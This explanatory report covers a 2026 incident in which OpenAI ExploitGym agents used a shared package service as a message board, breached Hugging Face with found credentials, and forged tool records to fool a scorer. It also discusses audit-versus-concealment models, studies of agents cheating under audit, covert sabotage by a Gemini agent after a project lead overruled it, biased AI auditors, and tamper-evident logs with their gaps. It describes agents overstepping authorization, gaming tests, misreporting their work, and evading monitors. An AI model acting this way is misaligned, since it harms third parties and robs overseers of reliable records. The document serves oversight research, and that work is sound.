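On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which describes what they found during six days at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The three investigators took no payment, but they used free access to OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could redact non-public information.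 They acknowledge that they made some drafting decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, but they stand by their conclusions.

### A test with impossible tasks

The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent receives software with a known flaw and must turn the flaw into a working attack. The agent proves that the attack worked by retrieving a secret value called a flag. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) set a second condition in *ExploitGym*, under which another AI agent reads the full record of the attempt and judges whether the first agent used the intended flaw or took a shortcut.

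Some of the tasks are impossible, because not every flaw can lead to a working attack and it's hard to tell in advance which ones can. Before the incident, there were 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident.

OpenAI restarted its ExploitGym runs on 7 July with tens of thousands of agents, some of which could work for days. About 95% of the agents later involved in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, without its usual filters against hacking. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, but they all shared a service for installing software packages. Agents that were stuck discovered they could leave messages for each other on it.

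By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board. One agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and shared them, and the next day it found a way to read files on the company's servers. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join the attack. About 700 took part, and they reached Hugging Face's production systems and copied private data and code. Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out on 13 July. OpenAI didn't connect the attack with its own agents until a week later.

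### The message board as shared memory

The main board began when an agent with an impossible task asked for help. About ten hours later, a new agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget, and the first agent gave it a file of findings. The new agent learned which leads the first had already checked, skipped them, and went on to coordinate projects involving hundreds of agents.

The board also outlasted individual runs. The agents' workspaces sometimes reset, returning an agent to an earlier state and removing its recent activity from its transcript. Messages on the board survived these resets, so agents began to back up their notes there. After one reset, an agent found messages it had written but didn't remember sending. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model recovered secret keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package service, and used them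 to regain administrator access to the service.

Nobody had designed this memory. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that such boards often began when one agent left a note in a shared system, usually as a memory aid for itself, and other agents found it. Agents had been doing this in training since May. OpenAI cleared an earlier board on 6 July when it rebuilt the package service, but agents created a new one within days.

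Wijk and colleagues believe that the group did things that no single agent of similar ability could have done, even with much more time. Some experiments required an agent to end its own run so that the others could learn from what happened. But the group never found a general way past the scorer during the period studied. The investigators also couldn't tell how much of the coordination was useful. Unlike Meta's test of shared logs, the incident had no comparison group.

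Any agent could post on the board under any name, so the name on a message did not reliably identify its author. After an accidental impersonation on 13 July, 19 agents published keys for signing their messages and sent 429 signed messages by the end of the day. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions didn't cover them. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first one carried on, reasoning that "GO authorization arrived!" The message didn't show that its sender had any authority to approve this, and a valid signature wouldn't have shown it either.

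### A check that didn't exist

Within hours of the first message, agents had worked out how to get the flag for any task without attacking the software. Submitting that flag would have been enough, because OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how an agent had obtained it. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper, which says that capturing the flag is necessary but not sufficient, and they assumed OpenAI used the same judge as the paper.

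The board's founder passed this on to its successor as fact. It described the paper accurately but was wrong about the test they were taking. Like the false lessons in the previous section, agents drew it from a true record, and it spread through a shared memory with no attacker involved.

Agents expected the judge to look for the flag's first appearance in a transcript. An agent that had already seen the flag considered itself "poisoned" (the agents' own word, unrelated to context poisoning) and thought that even a convincing attack later wouldn't help. Some agents therefore warned newcomers not to look at the flag. A newcomer that followed this advice would have a cleaner transcript without altering any entries, so an auditor who checked only for alterations would find nothing wrong.

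Other agents tried to replace the target software with an easier version, interfere with the scorer, or falsify their transcripts. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of these efforts. The investigators had AI agents classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour:

| Motive, with overlaps | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
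| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were motivated more by learning about the scorer than by stealing answers. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions. The two motives are hard to separate, and the investigators didn't have time to check the classifications carefully. Whichever motive was stronger, many agents wanted other agents' logs. An important coordinator of the attack reasoned that even failed attempts could help, because "logs could have novel exploration". Detailed transcripts can therefore be worth stealing, which is a reason to restrict access to them even if they contain no personal data.

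OpenAI notes that the agents did all this "for no improvement on evaluation score". Merely expecting a check gave them a reason to tamper with the record. The incident doesn't show that this expectation made them behave worse overall, because there was no comparison group that expected no check. The agents had also started cheating before they began to worry about how it would look.

### How much tampering there was

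At least 20% of the agents whose transcripts the investigators examined showed clear interest in altering the record. The AI classifier that produced this figure seems to have used a narrow definition. Looser estimates, which also counted some other ways of interfering with the scorer, were about 50%.

Far fewer agents managed to create false tool records, meaning entries that misreport what a tool did. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%, contain them. All those the investigators found were small, obvious tests. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears to have printed "SPOOFTEST". The investigators found no agent that had used false records to fake a whole solution, and none that had changed earlier entries in the transcripts OpenAI supplied.

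A more skilful falsification would have been harder to find. Wijk and colleagues argue that if any agent had produced one, they would also expect to see cases between a crude test and a perfect forgery, and they saw none. The argument is sensible, but it relies partly on AI classifiers that missed some of the crude tests.

The percentages apply only to agents that had found the board, because the investigators' main set of transcripts came from a search for its address. Most of the agents OpenAI launched never used the board. The percentages also can't be applied to ordinary products, because the main model was a research prototype and OpenAI ran the test without its production safeguards. OpenAI later found that agents' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's production harness and instructions. That experiment measured break-ins,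 so it doesn't show whether tampering would also fall.

The investigators' remit ended on 13 July. By 19 July, agents had gained much deeper access to OpenAI's systems, which could have given them new ways to alter records. The finding that nobody rewrote past entries therefore covers only the first week.

When agents explained why they wanted to alter transcripts, they always gave the automated scorer as the reason. Searches for attempts to deceive people found only a few weak cases. The clearest were harmless-sounding descriptions that agents attached to malicious files and code changes at Hugging Face. OpenAI reports "little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers", but Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't answer when Reuters asked whether there had been any. The intended target makes little practical difference to an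 auditor, since a record falsified to fool a scorer will also mislead a person.

### Which records held up

Investigators could draw on some records but not others:

| Record | What it was good for | Weaknesses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transcripts supplied by OpenAI | Tool calls, outputs and reasoning for each agent | Some false tool records, missing stretches and no times for individual actions |
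| Log files in the agents' workspaces | Little, because agents could edit them | Agents did edit them |
| A copy of the main message board | What agents told each other, and a check on the transcripts | Unverified names, and messages sent elsewhere are missing |

The transcripts remained the authoritative record because OpenAI logged them separately, so changes to the files in an agent's workspace did not affect them. Agents often realised this. One that was considering editing a workspace file described it as "Not source of truth". The incident supports keeping the log out of the agent's reach, as Anthropic does in Managed Agents.

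These transcripts still contained false tool records, because the agents had interfered with what the tools reported rather than with the log, which stored the false reports unchanged. A separate record might have exposed them, as with a false result from LogAct's Executor. The transcripts also showed the agents' preparations, so investigators could tell from what point a transcript might be unreliable.

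OpenAI's technical report says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs its graders or monitors receive. This is hard to reconcile with 96 transcripts that contain false outputs. The two reports may refer to different logs or different runs, but neither explains the discrepancy. The outside investigators hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication.

To find out how complete the transcripts were, the investigators picked 100 messages from the board at random and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the action that had posted each one. It found the exact action for 93 and a likely author for six more. Brömme's coverage measure requires this kind of outside count, and the sample gives a C of 0.93 for posts on the board. Resets and transcripts that ended early seem to explain most of the missing actions.

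OpenAI selected the first set of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, and later found that they covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. In a post on X, Greenblatt recalls that the team learned about the false tool records only on its third visit, when it had the fuller set. An earlier AI search for deception had also missed them. An investigator who accepts a company's selection of logs should therefore ask how the company chose them and test the selection against another record.

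The missing times made it harder to establish who had influenced whom. The investigators estimated the time of each action from moments when an agent had seen the time. In about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds and the largest was about nine hours. The tests were concentrated in stretches with many known times.

The board was also an incomplete record. OpenAI estimates that its copy holds at least 95% of the unauthorised messages sent through the package service, but agents also exchanged files through outside services. Some agents tried to delete or edit messages. The investigators saw none succeed and think it unlikely that agents changed the copy in any important way, but they can't rule it out because OpenAI made the copy on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the service.

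### Using AI to read the logs

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so nobody could read them all in six days. The investigators gave most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and used about $400,000 worth of model access. They searched the full set of transcripts twelve times, each time for a different kind of behaviour. Other AI agents then studied the most striking examples and wrote well over a thousand pages of reports. The investigators checked what they could by hand.

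The search for false tool records missed several known cases, including one by the agent that founded the board, so the count of 96 is a minimum. In other work, an AI agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

Errors of judgement were harder to catch. An agent in the incident had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a harmless-sounding description. The AI agent that wrote this up didn't make clear that the change was malicious and its description deceptive. A second AI agent, asked to review the write-up, suggested that it might have overstated the problem, partly because other participants in the attack had approved the change on the message board. The reviewer was treating their approval as permission, just as the agents in the incident had.

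GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models under investigation. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its analysis but aren't confident that they would have detected any. They also worried that reading about agents working together against the rules could make an AI reader more likely to do the same. A model from another developer would at least not have been reviewing its own conduct. Hugging Face had started to reconstruct the attack with its own open-source models, according to OpenAI's first disclosure in July.

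The investigators say they couldn't have done similar work in the time available without AI, which led them to many passages they could then check. AI was much less reliable when they had to accept its conclusions. Greenblatt says its reports were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, even though the models doing the analysis were about as capable as the ones they were studying. *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) treats the investigation as a real-world test of whether AI can protect people from rogue AI and concludes that AI "came up short", which seems too harsh given how much it helped the investigators.

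### What the agents' reasoning revealed

The agents' written reasoning was the best evidence of their intent. A tool call can show that an agent edited a log file, but an auditor might mistake the edit for routine cleanup. In its reasoning, one agent proposed a "sanitized fake trajectory" that it hoped the scorer would use instead of the real one. Agents also wrote that they were exceeding their instructions. One noted, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

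The agents seem to have made no effort to disguise any of this. A search for agents that had manipulated their reasoning to fool the scorer found none. "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" one agent wrote. This is odd, because the judge in the ExploitGym paper receives the full record of an attempt. Wijk and colleagues aren't sure of the reason, but suggest that agents may have learned not to worry about their reasoning because OpenAI tries to avoid training on it. If so, the reasoning was useful as evidence partly because the agents didn't expect anyone to use it against them.

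The evidence was also available earlier, but nobody used it. OpenAI had software that monitors agents' reasoning, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company says its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably optimistic, since OpenAI improved its monitoring with the incident in mind.

The investigators found between three and six agents that considered telling a person about the misconduct, but none that tried to.

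People had also seen some of the signs. On 27 June, responders traced unusual network activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package service as a message board, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind its most serious alerts unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

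## Whether more auditing reduces misconduct or increases concealment

Some agents in the July incident tried to falsify their transcripts because they expected a check. More checks might have improved their behaviour or just made them hide more. In the economic model presented in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026), more auditing deters some violations, but agents that still break the rules put more effort into hiding it.

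### What the model assumes

The model has a provider, such as an AI company, and an agent. The agent chooses between an authorised action and a violation. If it chooses the violation, it also decides how much to conceal, for example by rewriting a command history or routing a step through a part of the system that keeps fewer logs. Concealment takes effort but lowers the chance that an audit finds evidence. The provider sets the penalty and commits in advance to choosing audits at random, with odds the agent knows.

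Economists have long analysed human crime in a similar way. If people weigh the gain from an offence against the expected penalty, a large enough penalty deters them even when inspections are rare. But people can't pay fines larger than their wealth. An AI provider writes the agent's training objective, so it can make the penalty as large as it likes. It still has to base that penalty on evidence the agent may be able to alter.

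### A simplified example

This example uses invented numbers and is much simpler than the paper's model. Suppose the shop's refund agent gains 15 points by paying out £900 without a manager's approval, and loses 50 points if an audit proves the violation. The agent can conceal the violation by logging a false reason for the payment. It loses 2 points for doing so, but halves the chance that the evidence survives. An audit always finds surviving evidence.

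An open violation then has an expected cost of 50 times the audit rate, and a concealed one costs 2 plus 25 times the audit rate:

| Audit rate | Expected cost if open | Expected cost if concealed | What the agent does | Chance of detection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6% | 3 | 3.5 | Violates openly | 6% |
| 10% | 5 | 4.5 | Conceals | 5% |
| 35% | 17.5 | 10.75 | Conceals | 17.5% |
| 55% | 27.5 | 15.75 | Follows the rule | – |

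The agent starts concealing its misconduct when the audit rate reaches 8%, and follows the rule only when the rate exceeds 52%. If it couldn't alter the record, any rate above 30% would deter it.

More auditing can also make violations harder to find. When the shop raises its audit rate from 6% to 10%, the chance of detecting this agent's violation falls from 6% to 5%. A manager who counted only proven violations might conclude that the extra audits had improved the agent's behaviour, even though the agent breaks the rule as often as before.

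If another agent gains only 5 points from a violation, it stops committing violations once the audit rate passes 12%. Raising the rate from 6% to 35% would therefore stop this agent but lead the first one to conceal its violations.

Let g be the gain from a violation, s the penalty, c the amount of the gain lost by concealing the violation, and e the share of evidence that survives concealment. The audit rate must exceed both g/s, to deter an open violation, and (g − c)/(e × s), to deter a concealed one. In the example, these thresholds are 15/50, or 30%, and 13/25, or 52%.

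### When rare audits are enough

A larger penalty lowers both thresholds. If the shop's agent stood to lose 500 points instead of 50, an audit rate just above 5.2% would deter it. Gans and Holden find that rare audits can deter every type of agent in their model, but only if evidence of the violation survives concealment, the agent cannot learn in advance which actions the provider will audit, and the penalty can exceed the loss of the task's reward.

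The condition about evidence matters most for logs. If the refund agent can give up 2 points to erase all the evidence, e is zero and no penalty or audit rate will deter it, because an audit would find nothing. The provider then has to protect the evidence, make the agent give up more points to erase it than it gains from the violation, or reduce that gain. This is a strong reason to keep at least one record of the violation that the agent cannot reach.

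An agent that can find out whether it will be audited can break the rule only when it won't be. Suppose the refund agent loses 3 points by checking. It gains from checking first whenever the chance of no audit, multiplied by 15, is more than 3. To prevent this, the shop would have to audit at least 80% of refunds, however large the penalty. Relying on large penalties and rare audits is therefore especially vulnerable to an agent that can find out which refunds will be audited.

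If the penalty can only take away the task's reward, an agent with an impossible task is no worse off if an audit catches it cheating than if it stops, because it earns nothing either way. Gans and Holden think this contributed to what went wrong in July, along with a grader that was fixed in advance and worth learning about. The evidence of the main violation survived the attempts to alter it.

Rewarding an agent for stopping reduces what it gains from a violation. If the refund agent earned 5 points for telling the customer that it couldn't issue the refund, a violation would be worth only 10 points more than stopping, and the audit rate needed would fall from 52% to 32%. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since expanded its graders to reward a model for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

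### Penalties during training

Hochberg, an evolutionary biologist, reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that an agent thinks about penalties. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many behaviours, and training makes the rewarded ones more common. If a monitor removes the reward only from the cheating it detects, the cheating it misses is still rewarded. Training can therefore favour concealment even if the model never plans to hide anything.

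In Hochberg's model, a penalty on detected cheating makes concealed cheating more rewarding than open cheating when

d_O − d_K > c

where d_O and d_K are the chances of detecting open and concealed cheating, and c is the cost of concealment as a share of the reward. On an impossible task, the penalty ends cheating only if d_K > 1 − c − k, where k is the cost of cheating itself. If c and k are both 0.05, the monitor has to catch more than 90% of concealed cheating. On tasks that the model is confident it can solve, the same penalty can restore honest work.

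A penalty can seem to work for some time because concealed cheating may be rare at first. The monitor flags less as open cheating disappears, but concealed cheating then gradually replaces open cheating. Larger fines don't necessarily help. If an agent already benefits from concealment on an impossible task, a fine can eliminate concealment only if the monitor flags concealed cheating more often than it wrongly flags honest behaviour. In one of Hochberg's examples, the fine would have to be more than 8.7 times the reward.

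Hochberg describes an experiment by Baker and colleagues that supports this argument. They penalised a reasoning model whenever a second model detected it cheating. After prolonged training, the model still cheated but no longer revealed its intent in its written reasoning, which made that reasoning worse evidence. To avoid this effect, OpenAI leaves the training rewards unchanged when its misalignment monitors flag a sample, but this means the model may still be rewarded for the flagged behaviour.

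### Telling agents that an auditor will check

In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) tested whether agents cheat less when they expect an audit. They gave seven models 20 small coding tasks, each with five tests. One test contradicted the written specification, so an agent couldn't both follow the specification and pass every test. In half the runs, they notified the agent that a human auditor would review every logged file change. They counted an agent as cheating if it edited the tests or changed its code to pass the contradictory one.

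| Model | Cheated without the notice | Cheated with the notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 75% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67% | 63% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 68% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% |

The notice clearly affected two models, but its effect across the five models in the main, preregistered test wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Ozer and Nti added Kimi and Gemini later, so Kimi's large drop is exploratory.

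These figures measure cheating, not concealment, so they test only half of Gans and Holden's prediction. The models differed greatly in what they disclosed. Kimi clearly explained the conflict to the user in 70 of its 83 cheating runs, and Gemini in none of its 120. Gemini ignored the notice and left the conflict out of its reports, so an agent can conceal a problem even when auditing doesn't seem to affect its behaviour.

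A clearer instruction worked much better than the notice. Ozer and Nti told the agents that the specification took priority, and that they should leave the contradictory test failing and explain why. None of the seven models cheated in any of the 280 runs. Some of the earlier cheating may have come from uncertainty about what the user wanted, since the original instructions also said a task would be accepted only if every test passed. Before spending more on audits, the shop should therefore make sure its agent knows how to ask a manager.

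Models also differ in how they respond to stronger oversight. In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, Anto and Vazquez had AI agents set prices in a simulated market with two sellers, where the agents tended to charge more than the competitive price. The researchers tried logging the agents' decisions, asking for one revision, and vetoing prices. A veto brought Claude Sonnet 4 down to the competitive price, and a request for revision worked best on DeepSeek-Chat V3. GPT-5.4 mini kept its prices too high under all three.

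How the auditor chooses what to check also matters. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) examines reports in which a model states how much each factor influenced its answer. In the paper's calculations, a perfectly rational agent hid 36.9% of the factors under a rule called proportional auditing, but reported all of them truthfully when the choice of checks didn't depend on its report. Making 10% of the auditing independent of the report brought truthful reporting back to about 98%. Real models also switched from hiding factors to reporting them truthfully when the researchers explicitly showed them the rewards.

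The shop could make the same mistake by choosing which refunds to audit based on the reasons its agent logs. The agent would then benefit from logging reasons that look routine. Picking at least some refunds at random from the payment company's records would avoid this.

### Altered records in practice

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that agents in one of its hacking tests had taken unauthorised actions on the open internet. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* describes 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol took two, and the other five models tested took none. One Mythos 5 agent created fake identities and pressured an open-source project's maintainer to approve malicious code. When someone challenged it, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity.

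This fits the prediction that an agent under scrutiny may conceal more instead of stopping. But the test involved only one agent and had no comparison group. The institute had also switched off the developers' safety filters and misconfigured some of the prompts. It had no monitoring designed for the test, but its general monitoring detected unusual network traffic. Scientific American doesn't report that the agent changed the institute's own logs.

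Anthropic's case studies from the same summer used simulations. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which the founder of a failing startup asks an agent to tidy up a spreadsheet by removing a $35,000 payment to himself. The researchers ran the scenario 20 times on each of 13 models. In 119 of the 260 runs, the agent altered company records that could be evidence. DeepSeek V4 did so in all 20 of its runs, GPT-5.5 in 13, Claude Opus 4.8 in one, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking the models by these figures because they had searched for scenarios that would produce failures.

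The agent was mostly helping the founder hide his misconduct, so penalizing the agent for its own violations may not address the problem. If people can ask an agent to edit an audit log, the log needs protection from those people as well as from the agent.

Another simulation comes closer to Gans and Holden's model. An agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to a training experiment, and the project lead overruled it. The agent reasoned that cancelling the job would alert the team and concluded, "The key, then, is to intervene subtly." It replaced the experiment's data with zeros, let the job finish normally and reported success. Gemini intervened in 19 of 20 runs, 11 of them covertly. Among the other 11 models, only Kimi K2.6 intervened covertly, in one run. In the run described here, Gemini admitted what it had done after the project lead asked whether the job had used the approved data.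 A specific question can therefore reveal something that a normal-looking log doesn't show, though an auditor can't count on an honest answer.

A model acting as the auditor may also be biased. Lynch and colleagues gave models transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether it had followed the instruction, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". When told that the "non-compliant" label would be used to train future models not to refuse, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of 90 attempts. When told that the "compliant" label would be used that way, it was wrong in only 3.3%. Models from other companies were wrong in at most 14.4% of attempts when told the "non-compliant" label would be used for this training, but the researchers had chosen refusals that Claude models were likely to care about.

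The simplified example assumes that an auditor always reports the evidence it finds. If an AI auditor changes its findings because of how someone will use them, more audits by the same model would repeat the bias. A stricter definition of compliance and an option to decline both reduced this bias but didn't eliminate it. The company could also avoid telling the auditor what will happen to its findings, and have people check a random sample.

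METR's list *Documented AI Agent Incidents* gives some reassurance about logs. By June 2026 it covered 44 incidents, many from real use, in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions. In 25 of them the agent both overstepped its task and deceived someone, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent in these incidents effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from its transcript or other logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all 44.

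An agent that erased the evidence would probably never appear on the list. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or withheld worse incidents. The list also predates the July incident and two cases that OpenAI disclosed in October. ABC News reported that OpenAI's agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one of them then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI had no satisfying explanation, so these cases don't establish that the agents were trying to avoid an audit.

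### Whether a trained model has incentives

An agent in an economic model has a known gain from each action and chooses the best one, but nobody can look up a trained AI model's gains. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) describes the behaviour of AI systems as a by-product of training rather than an explicit design choice. Asking the model what it would do doesn't establish those gains either. GPT-5.6 Sol never chose a shortcut in Ozer and Nti's 200 hypothetical dilemmas, but it cheated in 86% of their coding runs.

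Weiß (2026), in *Joshua Gans über den HuggingFace-Incident*, quotes a blog post in which Gans observes that some of the July agents sacrificed themselves for the group although, as far as anyone knows, their rewards didn't include helping it. "I don't think we have a theory that can explain it," Gans wrote, less than two months before his paper with Holden came out. In that paper, Gans and Holden accept that a stated penalty doesn't necessarily change how an agent ranks its actions.

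"Incentive" is most useful for describing training, where rewards and penalties change the model. Once the shop is using the agent, there are no points to deduct. If the shop raises its audit rate from 6% to 35%, the agent has no reason to change its behavior unless someone tells it about the increase, retrains it or puts the audit results in its memory. Ozer and Nti's notice didn't mention a penalty either, so the models that responded had presumably learned in training to behave differently when someone might be watching.

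The simplified example is therefore more useful for deciding what to test than for setting an audit rate. The shop could give its agent test refunds at several audit rates and compare the audit's findings with a separate record that the agent doesn't know about. It should measure how often the agent breaks the rule and how many violations the ordinary audit misses. Hochberg recommends a similar comparison between the monitor used in training and an independent one.

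### When the log is also the agent's memory

If the agent relies on its log as memory, it also loses information when it erases an entry. Suppose the entry about the £900 refund contains details worth 6 points to the agent in later work. Erasing it then lowers the agent's payoff by 8 points instead of 2, and the audit rate needed to deter a violation falls from 52% to 30%, the same as if the agent couldn't alter the record at all.

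A false entry can have the opposite effect. Suppose a logged "manager approved" lets later runs skip the approval step, and this is worth 4 points to the agent. Concealment then gives the agent a net gain of 2 points, and the shop has to audit more than 68% of refunds to deter a violation. The agent would still gain from the false entry if there were no audits, because later runs could skip approval.

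The protection against deletion is the weaker of the two effects. The agent could copy the useful details elsewhere before it deletes the entry, much as the July agents backed up their notes on a message board. The loss may also affect a later run that the agent has no reason to care about during the current one. The shop shouldn't rely on an agent to preserve evidence just because the agent can use it.

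Memory can also help an agent predict audits. If the log shows which past refunds an auditor opened, the agent may notice that they were all above £400 and break the rules only on smaller ones. The shop can prevent this by choosing which refunds to audit at random, after the agent has acted, and by keeping the auditor's selections out of the agent's memory. The shop can still correct the agent's mistakes, as long as the correction doesn't reveal why the auditor picked that refund.

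## Chained and signed logs and what they can prove

Audits deter an agent only if evidence of a violation survives. Keeping the log out of the agent's reach helps, but the shop, or an employee with access, could still change the log before an auditor sees it. Hash chains, signatures and copies of a hash kept outside the shop can reveal such changes. These methods require few resources, and many designs for agent logs now include them, but they prove less than a phrase like "tamper-proof log" suggests.

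### Three refunds in a chain

A hash function turns any text into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, but changing a single character gives a completely different one. Cryptographers design these functions so that nobody can practically find two texts with the same hash.

Suppose a later agent did split the refund on order 4471, and the shop's log has three entries:

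| i | Entry | Hash stored with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 12 November: £900 refund on order 4471, denied | h₁ = H(h₀, entry₁) |
| 2 | 3 December: £450 refund on order 4471, paid | h₂ = H(h₁, entry₂) |
| 3 | 3 December: £450 refund on order 4471, paid | h₃ = H(h₂, entry₃) |

The general rule is h_i = H(h_(i-1), entry_i), where H is the hash function and h₀ is a fixed starting value. Each hash therefore depends on every entry before it. To check the log, an auditor repeats the calculation from h₀ and compares the results with the stored hashes.

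Without entry 1, the two payments look like ordinary refunds, so anyone hiding the split would want to remove it. If they delete it and change nothing else, the auditor calculates H(h₀, entry₂), which doesn't match the stored h₂. But the calculation involves no secret, so someone who controls the whole log can delete entry 1, recalculate the hashes of the other two entries and store the new values, which produces a shorter but consistent chain.

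The auditor can detect a rebuilt chain only if someone outside the shop holds an earlier hash. If the shop had sent h₃ to its accountant on the evening of 3 December, the rebuilt chain would end in a value that doesn't match the accountant's copy. Storing a hash outside the log like this is called anchoring.

| Change to the log | Detected from the chain alone? | Detected if the accountant holds h₃? |
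| --- | --- | --- |
| Change £900 to £90 in entry 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Delete entry 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Swap entries 1 and 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Delete entry 3 | No | Yes |
| Delete entry 1 and recalculate the later hashes | No | Yes |
| Never write entry 1 at all | No | No |

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) confirmed the fourth row in a short test. Its checks caught altered entries and forged signatures but missed deletions from the end of the chain, because nothing recorded its expected length. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes a simple remedy for an open-source logging package. An outside witness regularly stores the number of entries along with the latest hash.

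An anchor covers only the entries that came before it. If the accountant had received h₁ in November and nothing since, the shop could still rewrite both December payments.

The shop signs h₃ digitally with a secret private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Since h₃ depends on all three entries, one signature covers the whole log. An outsider or employee without the private key can no longer replace the log unnoticed, but the shop still can, because it can rebuild the chain and sign it again. An anchor can also protect the log against changes by the shop itself.

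### Secure logs in the 1990s

Most of these techniques predate AI agents by decades. In *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, Schneier and Kelsey (1998) considered a machine that an attacker might eventually take over, such as an electronic wallet. They credited the hash chain to earlier work, including Haber and Stornetta's 1991 paper on time-stamping documents, and added a key that changes with every entry.

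The machine starts with a secret key A₀, which it shares with a trusted computer. For each entry, it uses the current key to calculate a code that authenticates the latest hash in the chain. It then replaces the key with a hash of itself, A_(j+1) = H(A_j), and erases the old one. An attacker who takes over the machine gets only the current key and cannot calculate earlier keys from it, so they cannot forge the codes on earlier entries. The trusted computer knows A₀, so it can calculate every key and check the whole log.

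Schneier and Kelsey acknowledged that once an attacker controls the machine, it will log whatever the attacker wants, and that cryptography can reveal a deletion but cannot prevent it. Kelsey later wrote in an email, quoted by Travis H. (2006) in *Interesting bit of a quote*, that such logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written". For an AI agent, the logging machine is usually the harness.

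### Agent Flight Recorder

The most thorough recent version for agents comes from Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, published in September. Their recorder intercepts each tool call and writes one event with eight fields:

- the action the model proposed
- the rules that applied and their verdicts
- any human approval
- what actually ran
- what changed as a result
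- the sources the agent had retrieved
- the versions of the software involved
- any other agent that delegated the task

They deliberately leave out the model's written reasoning, partly because providers may forbid customers to log it. This is a real loss because the July incident showed how useful that reasoning can be.

The recorder converts each event into a standard sequence of bytes, since even a harmless difference in formatting would change the hash. It then chains the events and groups every 100 into a batch. Within a batch, it hashes the events in pairs and repeats this with the results until one value remains. This structure is a Merkle tree, and the last value is its root. To prove that the £900 denial belongs to a batch of 100, the shop only needs to supply about seven other hashes. The auditor doesn't have to see the other 99 events, which may concern other customers.

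The recorder also links each batch to the previous one. If M_t is the Merkle root of batch t, the recorder calculates R_t = H(M_t, R_(t-1)) and publishes R_t on a public blockchain. The blockchain receives only 32-byte hashes, not the log's contents.

Bindschaedler and colleagues assume that an attacker takes over the agent's machine at some point and then tries to change its history. They tested four kinds of change, each at ten positions in a log of 10,000 artificial events:

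| Change | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle batches | With anchoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edit an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder events | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Present a different history | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain alone did not detect edits to the last event or its deletion, because no later event depended on it. Batching detected both, but the log divided exactly into 100 batches, so the last event was in a completed batch. In everyday use, the newest events would often be in an unfinished batch with weaker protection.

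The last row is closest to the case where the shop rebuilds its whole log. The researchers recorded a second, internally consistent history, which was detectable only by comparison with the anchored values. The mathematics makes these results fairly predictable, so the test mainly confirms that the software works.

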